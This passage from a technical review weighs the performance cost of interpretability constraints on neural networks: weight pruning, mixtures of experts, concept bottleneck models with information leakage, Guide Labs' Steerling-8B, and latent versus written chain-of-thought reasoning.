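| Trivia questions | Memory | 30% |
| Common web questions | Memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a passage | Memory or prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts known facts | Prompt | 70% |
| Sorting points into two classes | Prompt | 60% |

Recall therefore failed well before the ability to use information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained dense models of different sizes. Recall seems to depend on the number of parameters, whether a model has lost some or started with fewer.

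The loss also depends on how hard the task is. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights and made the same tasks harder by giving the model fewer examples, adding answer options to multiple-choice questions, or putting the answer in a longer passage. Each time, performance fell more on the harder version. One model could lose 14% of its weights without getting worse when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none.

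Recall may also explain some of these results, since a model with fewer examples in its prompt has to rely more on what it already knows. It doesn't explain the results for longer passages, which still contain the answer. Further training after pruning did not restore the lost performance on difficult tasks, so Yin and colleagues concluded that even the smallest weights store knowledge these tasks need.

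### Reasoning models that don't stop

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and pruning can make them both less accurate and slower. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, traced part of the problem to the calibration text. Developers usually calibrate on ordinary web pages, but a reasoning model mostly processes its own chain of thought. Lucas and colleagues therefore added the model's own reasoning to the calibration text, deleted half the weights, and tested the models on 500 mathematics problems.

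| Calibration text | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Test time, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 83.2% | 93.6% | 23 minutes |
| Web pages | 35.6% | 74.4% | 135 minutes |
| Mathematics problems | 49.6% | 81.2% | 116 minutes |
| Problems and the model's own reasoning | 66.4% | 90.0% | 35 minutes |

At each size, the pruned models have the same number of weights, so most of the larger model's loss under web calibration came from deleting the wrong weights. The smaller model lost much more even with the best calibration, probably because it had less capacity to spare.

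Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, refined the calibration text further. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, estimated how much each sentence affected what followed, and gave more weight to influential sentences in correct solutions and less to influential sentences in incorrect ones. They also counted how often a half-pruned model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote until it reached the length limit. This happened on 52.2% of problems after calibration on web pages, 32.8% after calibration on the model's own reasoning, and 16.2% with the new method, compared with 0.8% for the unpruned model.

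Better calibration only delayed the collapse. The 7-billion-parameter model still solved about 46% of the problems with 70% of its weights removed, but almost none with 80% removed. The exact gains are also uncertain, because Lucas and colleagues reported an accuracy of 66.4% for the half-pruned small model, while their method reached only 52.8% in the *OBC-Prune* tests.

A pruned model that fails to finish its answers may still be able to reason. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems that the unpruned model had solved. Raising the share of weights removed from 50% to 60% increased unfinished answers from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. About 41% of the unfinished answers already contained the correct result, usually in the first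 seventh of the text. Letting the pruned model write four times as much barely improved its accuracy on a harder test.

The pruned model could still predict where to stop reasoning. When the researchers gave it the unpruned model's reasoning, it assigned a probability of over 90% to stopping where the unpruned model had stopped. But when it generated its own reasoning, it often repeated itself. After one repetitive paragraph, the next was also repetitive about a third of the time, compared with 3% for the unpruned model.

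The researchers found a direction in the model's activity that separates answers that finish from answers that loop, and pushed the activity along it. This raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points in the models they highlighted, so some of the loss was recoverable without changing any weights, but the rest was harder to recover. At 60% sparsity, retraining the remaining weights raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems from 14.7% to 33.4%, though some of that gain may come from the retraining data, which a larger model had written. At 70% sparsity, the model rarely identified the stopping point.

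Small faults are more likely to cause failure in long answers because they have more chances to occur. If a model has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in each paragraph, it will finish a five-paragraph answer 98% of the time but a hundred-paragraph answer only 61% of the time. Short tests like those Jin and colleagues used would hardly detect the problem. Tasks that require long reasoning may therefore suffer more from a constraint than shorter tasks that are equally hard at each step.

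### Adding experts

A mixture of experts keeps all its parameters but leaves most of them idle on each token. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the number of active ones, which determines most of the compute per token. When Samy Jelassi, Clara Mohri and colleagues added experts in the 2024 paper *Mixture of Parrots*, memorisation kept improving while reasoning levelled off.

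Their theory explains the difference with two kinds of problem. In one, the model receives a list of links between points and has to decide whether a two-step path leads from point A to point B. Such a path exists if some point is both on the list of points that A links to and on the list of points that link to B. In a transformer with one layer, the attention heads have to bring information about both lists to the same position before any expert can compare them. For two arbitrary lists over V points, this takes on the order of V bits. If H heads each carry m numbers with b bits of precision, the model therefore needs

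m·H·b ≥ c·V,

where c is a constant. The number of experts doesn't appear in the condition, because the experts see only what the attention heads have delivered. With 10,000 points and 16-bit numbers, the heads need to carry about 625 numbers between them, ignoring the constant. If they can't, no number of experts will solve every case, while a dense model that is somewhat wider can.

Looking up facts is different because each question concerns only a small part of what the model has stored. Suppose a model with 64 experts has to memorise a million phone numbers. If the router always sends the same name to the same expert, each expert stores about 16,000 numbers, and only one expert has to run for each question. The total number of parameters limits how many numbers the model can store, but the number of active parameters can stay small.

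The experiments largely agreed with the theory. Extra experts helped models memorise an artificial phone book but helped much less with finding paths in graphs. Jelassi and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts and dense language models. The mixtures of experts did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about the world, but worse on mathematics.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Taishi Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) varied total parameters, active parameters and the number of experts used per token. Recall improved steadily with total parameters, but accuracy on mathematical word problems levelled off and sometimes fell, even while training loss kept improving. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned better. Reasoning also suffered when models had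 too little training text per parameter. Reinforcement learning and extra computation during answering did not change these patterns.

Equal loss therefore doesn't guarantee equal ability. A compute multiplier compares models at equal loss, so it may not reflect differences in how well they reason. Measuring how a transparency constraint affects reasoning requires testing reasoning directly.

### Deleted weights and idle weights

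In both pruned networks and mixtures of experts, recall follows the total number of parameters that remain, including idle ones. Pruning harms recall before it harms the use of information in the prompt. A fact stored in deleted weights is lost unless other weights also hold it. A mixture of experts is good at recall and comparatively weak at reasoning. It keeps the weights of idle experts, so a fact stored in one is available whenever the router selects that expert.

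Reasoning depends more on what the model can compute for each token, and here too pruning differs from routing. Deleting individual weights doesn't change the number of units or attention heads. The heads can still carry as many numbers from one position to another, although they have fewer weights for choosing them. This may be why models can still do simple tasks based on the prompt after heavy pruning. Long reasoning, which requires thousands of such steps in a row, starts to fail sooner.

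Like pruned networks, weight-sparse transformers are wide but have few nonzero weights, so they should be relatively good at moving information around a prompt and relatively bad at storing facts. The clean circuits for quotation marks and brackets fit the prediction about moving information. The prediction about storing facts is less certain, because the position of each nonzero weight can also store information. A direct test would compare sparse and dense models with the same loss on questions they have to answer from memory.

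Neither pruning nor routing alone makes a model readable. Deleting half the weights of a unit with 4,096 inputs leaves 2,048, far too many for a person to follow. At the sparsity of the OpenAI models, about four would remain. A mixture of experts shows which experts handled a token, but nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, and Korznikov and colleagues note that the units still respond to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas in a mixture of weight-sparse experts. This might reduce the compute required. It might also let a model have more weights without becoming harder to read, because only some of them would be in use at once.

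## Can people name everything the answer depends on?

In a sparse or modular network, someone still has to work out what each part means. A concept bottleneck avoids this by fixing the meanings before training. How much performance it loses should depend on concept completeness, which is how much of the information needed to determine the answer is contained in the named concepts.

### How a concept bottleneck works

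The idea is older, but Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A first network, g, scores each concept in the input x. A second network, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The researchers tested this on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying bird species, with concepts such as wing colour. On both tasks, they reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks. Both tasks favoured the method, however, because doctors grade knees largely by looking for the same signs, and the researchers prepared the bird data so that each species has its own profile of concepts.

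A person can also correct the concepts. If the first network misses a bone spur, a radiologist can change that score, and the second network then updates the grade. Researchers use such corrections to test whether the second network relies on the concepts. If it does, its answers should get more accurate as people correct more concepts.

The two networks can learn in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

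λ·(concept loss) + (answer loss),

where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter. At λ = 0, nothing ties the concepts to their names, and the model is an ordinary network. The scores can be soft, meaning any number between 0 and 1, or hard, meaning that the model turns each one into a yes or a no before making its prediction.

### What a missing concept costs

Let X be the input, Y the answer, and C the concepts that the network computes from X. The entropy H(Y|X) measures how uncertain the answer remains once the input is known, and no model that sees the input can have a lower average log loss. A model that sees only the concepts can't do better than H(Y|C). The unavoidable extra loss is therefore H(Y|C) − H(Y|X). Because C comes from X, knowing C as well as X adds nothing, so H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). This gives

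extra loss = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;X|C).

This quantity, the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), is how much the input X reveals about the answer Y beyond what the concepts C reveal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a set of concepts as complete if this quantity is close to zero. The extra loss is a form of approximation error, so more data or compute cannot remove it.

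Suppose a network sorts pictures into four equally likely kinds: red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Its only concept is colour. The picture determines the answer, so H(Y|X) = 0. Colour alone leaves two equally likely kinds, so H(Y|C) is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The missing concept therefore adds one bit of loss and limits accuracy to 50%. Adding shape as a second concept removes this loss. Adding "warm colour" instead would change nothing, because it divides the pictures in the same way as "red".

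The best possible accuracy depends on how the concepts divide the answers, not on how many concepts there are. If the concepts can only sort N equally likely classes into G groups, that accuracy is G/N. Eight yes/no concepts have 256 combinations, which could be enough to tell 200 bird species apart, but a hundred plumage concepts can't separate two species with identical plumage.

People who correct concepts can also supply information that the input lacks. A radiologist who has examined the patient may know something that the X-ray doesn't show. A bottleneck with corrected concepts can then be more accurate than an opaque network given only the X-ray.

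### Misread concepts and missing ones

The formula assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its concepts, but real networks also make errors in predicting them. The usual test uses a set of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 yes/no concepts. Each species has its own combination of concepts, so the true concepts are complete. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares several designs on these birds and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

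| Design | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts | 67.5 | 69.6 | 39.3 |
| Hard concepts | 67.3 | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| Hard concepts with latent classes | 72.4 | 71.5 | 40.0 |

The ordinary hard bottleneck misidentifies about a third of the birds, although 95% of its concept predictions are right. At that rate, a description of 112 concepts contains five or six mistakes. Park's design, in the last row, learns which concepts tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat. Learning these patterns raised accuracy on birds by five points, even though the second network still received only yes/no concepts. At least part of the loss on birds therefore came from misreading concepts, and better models can reduce that part.

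Removing concepts does more damage. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. In tests with different numbers of concepts, missing concepts hurt independently trained bottlenecks more than jointly trained ones. Joint training seems to help because it lets the concept scores carry information that the concept names don't describe.

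### How leakage hides the cost

The coloured shapes show how this happens. Suppose the only concept is "red", and joint training leads the network to score red circles at 0.9, red squares at 0.8, blue circles at 0.2 and blue squares at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, every score is correct, so the concept appears to work perfectly. But the second network can use the exact scores to tell all four kinds apart, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

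These scores are less confident than they could be, which adds about 0.16 nats to the concept loss, but they can remove up to 0.69 nats from the answer loss. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 4. Even then, the network could leak through scores closer to 0 or 1, which add less to the concept loss.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in trained networks. The task has two yes/no concepts, and the answer is yes if either is present. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already reflected the second concept and the answer. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of those scores looked more like the answer's than the first concept's. The two concepts fully determine the answer, so a network may leak information even when the task doesn't require it.

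Leakage can hide a large loss of accuracy. On the task with 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a hybrid model whose second network received 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the model without leakage. The unnamed numbers made up this difference of 26 points, so someone who saw only the hybrid's score could wrongly conclude that 22 concepts are nearly enough.

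In Park's results for birds, replacing hard scores with soft ones gained only 0.3 points. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since 500 extra numbers can carry far more information than soft scores. But the difference is what we would expect if the bird concepts are more complete, because a bypass adds little when the concepts already identify the species.

### Is leakage always a failure?

Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as a failure, and their main example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts include tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. The model's score for tumour grade may also encode clues about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes those clues, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

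They measure leakage by how much more information a concept's score contains about the answer, or about other concepts, than its true label does. They report that these measures are much better than earlier ones at predicting how models respond to corrections. Besides incomplete concepts, they identify three causes of leakage: concept representations that can hold too much information, too little weight on concept accuracy, and a second network whose form doesn't suit the task.

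Parisini and colleagues' main case study is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. This model often matches the accuracy of opaque networks. They argue that it does so mainly because of information beyond the named concepts, and that it therefore favours accuracy over interpretability.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real sets of concepts are rarely complete, so banning leakage makes models too inaccurate to use. The paper splits each concept's representation into a part that corrections change and a remainder, and calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. First, the remainders, together called R, must carry the information about Y that the concepts miss, so that I(Y;R|C) is close to I(Y;X|C). Second, the part that corrections change must contain the information about the concept, so that correcting the concept has the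 right effect.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the answer loss when every concept has its true value. Under some simplifying assumptions, the lowest value of this term for a given R is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The labels fix H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the concepts C are known, so training can lower the loss only by making the bypass R more informative. The ideal bypass therefore carries exactly the information whose absence makes a strict bottleneck less accurate.

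Correcting concepts did not improve some leaky models until Espinosa Zarlenga gave the new term a large weight. With the new term, the hybrid bird model responded well to corrections and recognised the 22 named concepts about as well as the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the model without leakage shared an average of 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two models without leakage that started from different random seeds (4.5). A hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.0.

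This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its named concepts much as a strict bottleneck does, but it doesn't show how much of each answer comes from the 500 unnamed numbers. Given the two accuracy figures, at least 35% of the hybrid's correct answers must be for photographs that the strict model gets wrong. For those photographs, the named concepts alone probably can't explain the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with the same 22 concepts explains no more and is less accurate. However, a strict model's whole answer follows from the concepts, so when it is wrong, a reader can see which concept was wrong or missing. In the biopsy example, a doctor could safely correct the tumour grade in a model with benign leakage, but couldn't see or correct what the model had inferred about the spread of the cancer. Espinosa Zarlenga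 accepts that leakage may make corrections less reliable when new data differ from the training data.

The two sides mostly agree on how leakage works but disagree about how much of it users should accept. On either view, a leaky model's accuracy is poor evidence that its named concepts suit the task.

### A concept bottleneck for general text

Guide Labs applied the idea to general text, for which no suitable list of concepts existed. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags. Clustering and filtering reduced these to 33,732 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. In a small study, people who saw only the words most typical of a concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of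 cases and a borderline one in 27%.

The resulting model, Steerling-8B, is a transformer with a concept module just before its output layer. At each position, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The module splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself. The third, ε, is the residual. The output layer is linear, so a reader can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible token.

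The residual ε contains whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three always add up to h. When someone uses the model, its output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the module, which means the module doesn't limit what information reaches the output. Any effect on performance has to come from training, which rewards the model for detecting the right concepts, capturing the leftovers with unnamed concepts, and keeping the two kinds of concept from overlapping. Training also sometimes removes the residual at random so that the model can't rely on it completely.

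The named concepts alone are probably far from complete. Most of them describe what a passage is about. Knowing that a passage concerns investment and risk makes "stock" more likely, but it rarely determines the next word. There are enough concepts to give every token its own combination. The final version of Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named concepts at a time, and there are about 2^364 ways to choose 32 from the list, compared with about 100,000 tokens (roughly 2^17) in the model's vocabulary. But if "investing" and "risk" identified the exact next word, they would have to carry information beyond their names, which is called leakage.

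Guide Labs tries to prevent such leakage by giving the output layer the true concept labels, instead of the model's own predictions, for part of the training. In a small experiment, the company compared a run that kept using true labels half the time with one that phased them out early. Both runs performed equally well, but they differed when a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words it promoted. The average rating rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first run and stalled near 2.6 in the second. Concepts can therefore match their names poorly without any visible change in performance.

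### Training with and without the concept module

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* measures the module's effect on performance by comparing two kinds of transformer, each with and without the module. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, a diffusion model, fills in masked tokens. The company trained each version at four compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations, including the module's operations. The exponent in the table measures how quickly loss falls as compute increases, in a fit that assumes no floor on loss. The last column comes from a separate fit that includes a floor.

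| Model | Loss exponent | Fitted floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

In the fits, ten times as much compute lowers the loss of models with concepts by about 15%, compared with 13% and 11% for the models without concepts. If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others.

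Guide Labs has a more mundane explanation for the steep curve. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so it takes up a large share of the small ones. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, 18% when it has 800 million, and 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models can't make good use of so many concept parameters, which raises their loss and makes the curve look steeper than it would be among large models.

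The fitted floors are also hard to believe. Adding a constraint can't lower the best loss reachable with unlimited compute, so the lower floors more likely come from extrapolating from a few small models.

The paired runs are reasonable evidence that the penalty did not grow over the range tested. They are weaker evidence about a model of 8 billion parameters, because the company did not train a version of Steerling-8B without the module. The company's fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, but the model reached 2.72. With an exponent of 0.072, that error corresponds to about 1.8 times as much compute, so the fit is too imprecise to reveal a moderate penalty at this scale.

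The module's share of parameters falls only because the list of concepts stays fixed, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. The current design stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, so a million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling-8B. The company already compresses the vectors for unnamed concepts and could perhaps do the same for named ones, but compression may also reduce performance.

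### The benchmark scores

The table compares Steerling-8B with three open models of similar size, using percentages of correct answers. LLaDA is also a diffusion model.

| Test | Steerling-8B | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 76.0 | 70.5 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.2 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.9 | 79.1 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
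| MMLU (academic subjects) | 46.4 | 45.9 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.3 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 13.1 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.0 | 4.3 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 61.8 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six models, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, and Steerling-8B's average score was about 10% below theirs. So a model with a concept module can be useful, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the module reduces performance, because the models also differ in compute and training data. Most of the other models' scores were also reported by their own developers, who may have tested under different conditions.

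After the main stage of training, on 1.2 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B solved 14.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a mathematics test, and only 4.9% and 0.4% of those in two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. These scores seem at first to show an effect of the task. A list of topics might help least in mathematics and programming, because knowing that a passage is about arithmetic doesn't reveal the next digit.

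The company instead attributed the low scores to the training data, of which only slightly more than 100 billion tokens were mathematics or code. Its later experiments support this for mathematics. Training on another 10 billion tokens, half of them mathematics, raised the GSM8K score to 44.1% with the concept module still in place. The company had also started masking fewer tokens during training, but this can't explain the gain, because in a comparison on a mixture with less mathematics, GSM8K rose to 35.5% with heavy masking and only 32.8% with lighter masking.

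The evidence for programming is weaker. A second training stage of 150 billion tokens, about a fifth of them code, raised the two scores only to 8.5% and 11.0%. The training data may not fully explain why they are still low.

The module could still reduce performance more on mathematics than on prose, and the shortage of data could be hiding the difference. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model without the module on the same text, then compare the two models' losses on prose, mathematics and code separately.

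### What the unnamed paths carry

When Guide Labs removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was much higher from the start of training and never fell to the level reached with the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at around 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing would score 25%, so taking out the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

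This seems to contradict the company's earlier results. The 2025 design that Ismail and colleagues describe had no residual, and the output layer received only k̂ + û. Yet models with and without the module had almost the same average scores on five benchmarks, at three sizes and for both kinds of transformer.

A likely explanation is a change in how the model stores its unnamed concepts. In the earlier description, each unnamed concept has its own full vector. There are tens of thousands of these vectors, so û can point in any direction and reproduce nearly all of h. The 2026 design saves memory by building every unnamed vector from the same 256 basic ones. In the model without a residual, this confines û to 256 of the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions. The named concepts then have to represent the rest, which they can't do well while keeping their meanings.

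Two other experiments from the 2026 report fit this explanation. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 90% of each prediction when the unnamed concepts had full vectors, and about 80% when those vectors were compressed. Raising the number of unnamed concepts from three times to five times the number of named ones brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because the extra vectors came from the same 256 dimensions.

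If so, the earlier model did well without a residual because its unnamed concepts carried the information a residual would have carried. Unnamed concepts are easier to inspect than a residual, since a reader can study when each one is active and which words it promotes. But someone still has to interpret them after training, as with any opaque network.

No experiment in the 2026 report removes both the residual and the unnamed concepts, so it is unknown how much performance would drop if the model predicted text from the 33,732 named concepts alone. The company's main measure of how much the concepts contribute can't be used to estimate this drop, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that as training compute grows, more of each prediction passes through the concept module and less through the residual. But that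 increase may come from the unnamed concepts.

Changing a named concept and watching the output gives more direct evidence about that concept. After the main training stage, the company added the vectors of chosen concepts to the model's hidden states. This usually made the text express the chosen concept more strongly than a written instruction did, but the writing got noticeably worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried, a problem they associate with rarer concepts.

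*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes the problem to the lack of such changes during training. When the company added short training phases that included them, concept strength and text quality improved, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky bird models also began to respond properly only after training with corrected concepts. In both cases, having named concepts on the path to the output was not enough for people's changes to those concepts to work well.

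### Narrow tasks and open-ended text

Other language models with concept bottlenecks mostly handle narrower tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a 2025 project in which Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to choose concepts for classifying film reviews, business reviews and news articles. For the news articles, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. These are nearly the same as the four topics the model chooses between, so it is easy to make the set of concepts complete. The bottleneck should then reduce accuracy only slightly, but it also explains little, because a concept such as "sports news" restates the answer.

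Researchers have also put concept layers into protein models, but according to Guide Labs, earlier designs like these are much smaller than Steerling-8B and have far fewer concepts. The Backpack model doesn't name its word senses in advance, so it doesn't need a complete list of concepts, but people have to work out what each sense means.

Choosing concepts automatically makes long lists practical but doesn't make them complete. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that image classifiers with automatically chosen concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and that a pretrained model can recognise, which rules out some specialised fields. Open-ended text is harder still. Four topics are enough to sort a set of news articles, but the next word of an article often depends on a name, a number or a turn of phrase that no list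 of topics contains.

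## What does it cost to make a model reason in readable text?

Written reasoning is a bottleneck much like a layer of named concepts, but it uses ordinary words as the names. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on the model's activity at earlier ones, but only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A computation with more sequential steps than the network has layers therefore has to pass through the text.

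Making a model reason in readable text usually improves its performance, unlike most transparency constraints, because writing out steps lets the model solve problems that it can't solve in one pass. It lowers performance only relative to latent reasoning, which *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) defines as reasoning whose intermediate steps remain vectors and never become words.

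A vector can carry far more information than a token. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) puts the capacity of a token from a vocabulary V at log₂|V| bits, and that of a vector of d numbers, each with B reliable bits, at d·B bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers with one reliable bit each can carry 768 bits, about 50 times as much. Whether the extra capacity helps depends on how much information the next step needs.

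### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. An ordinary language model turns its last hidden state into a token and takes it as the next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the hidden state back in directly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 in stages, starting with full written solutions. At each later stage, hidden states replaced one more written step, until the model wrote only the answer.

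The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ProntoQA contains simple chains of deduction. In ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "every dax is a wug" and chooses which of two categories something belongs to. Most categories lead to several others, so the model has to search for a path.

| Method | GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
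| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Vectors (Coconut) | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training stages, no vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's training stages, placeholder tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

Reasoning in vectors was almost 20 points more accurate than reasoning in text on logical search, but almost 9 points less accurate on word problems. Part of the lower accuracy on word problems may come from taking fewer reasoning steps. Coconut used about 8 vectors and tokens in total per word problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning, and its accuracy rose when it replaced each written step with two vectors instead of one.

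Hao and colleagues think vectors help with search because they let the model delay its choice between branches. When the researchers made the model switch to words after one vector, it spread its probability over several next steps, and in one example the leading candidate had a probability of 0.33. After a second vector in that example, the model gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch. Waiting helps because the model evaluates a candidate more accurately when the candidate is close to the end of a path. A school mathematics problem usually has one main line of calculation, and each step needs the exact result of the previous one, so keeping several options open probably helps less.

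### A search with 81 endings

Suppose a search has three branches at each of four levels, and one of the 81 endings is correct. The tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes, and a model that writes down one node at a time may have to list them all. If it follows each branch to the end and then backtracks, it will write 62 nodes on average. If it never backtracks, it has to make four correct choices in a row, which happens 66% of the time if each choice is 90% reliable. A model that can hold every candidate at the current level in a vector needs only four steps.

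The limited capacity of tokens explains only part of this difference. Recording which of the 81 endings are still possible takes 81 bits, which a suitable code could fit into six tokens. But nobody could read that code without a key, and readable reasoning has to name the remaining endings.

How much reasoning in readable text hurts performance therefore depends on how many candidates the task requires the model to keep track of, and how early the model can rule them out. With eight levels, the tree has 9,840 nodes. A model reasoning in vectors would need only eight steps, but by the last step its vector would have to hold 6,561 candidates, which is more than the number of dimensions in many models.

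### What the theory requires

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that vectors can search in this way. Their task gives the model a network of one-way links and asks which of two points it can reach from a starting point. After c steps, the vector is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of points within c links of the start, and u_v is the vector for point v. The transformer needs only two layers. The first records where each link starts and ends. The second finds the links that start in V_c, adds the points they lead to, and then removes noise and evens out the weights. After enough steps to reach every accessible point, the model checks which of the two candidates the vector contains.

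The number of steps is at most the graph's diameter, the largest number of links needed to get from one point to another. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer reasoning in text takes on the order of n² steps for n points, though nobody has proved that text needs that many. The construction also gives every token a vector perpendicular to all the others, so the model's width has to grow with its vocabulary. Large language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so they would have to hold the candidates in superposition.

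Xu and Sato (2025) extend the idea beyond search in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They describe a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others. Reasoning in text can work through the calculations one by one, so the number of steps grows with the network's size, meaning how many calculations it contains. Latent reasoning can do all the calculations at one level together, so the number of steps grows with the depth, meaning how many levels there are. In the example above, the size is 120 and the depth is 4. The latent model has to be large enough to do a whole level at once. The proof that text can't match it in equally few steps relies on a standard but unproved assumption about computational complexity.

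Reasoning in text has an advantage over latent reasoning when a problem calls for random sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has. A model that writes its reasoning picks tokens at random as it goes, so it can run many random trials. The latent models in the proof use no randomness until they produce an output token. This result also depends on an unproved assumption.

Xu and Sato then trained small models on four tasks that allow parallel computation. Their latent models were looped transformers, which pass the whole input through the same layers several times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

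| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 text steps | 64 text steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of 64 operations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether two points connect | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Looped models needed fewer steps, but models reasoning in text matched them on most tasks when given enough steps. One loop does more arithmetic than one text step because it reprocesses the whole input, although Xu and Sato argue that the two methods take similar amounts of time. For each of the last two tasks in their table, they list two problem sizes, 32 and 16, apparently one for each method, so those comparisons may favour text.

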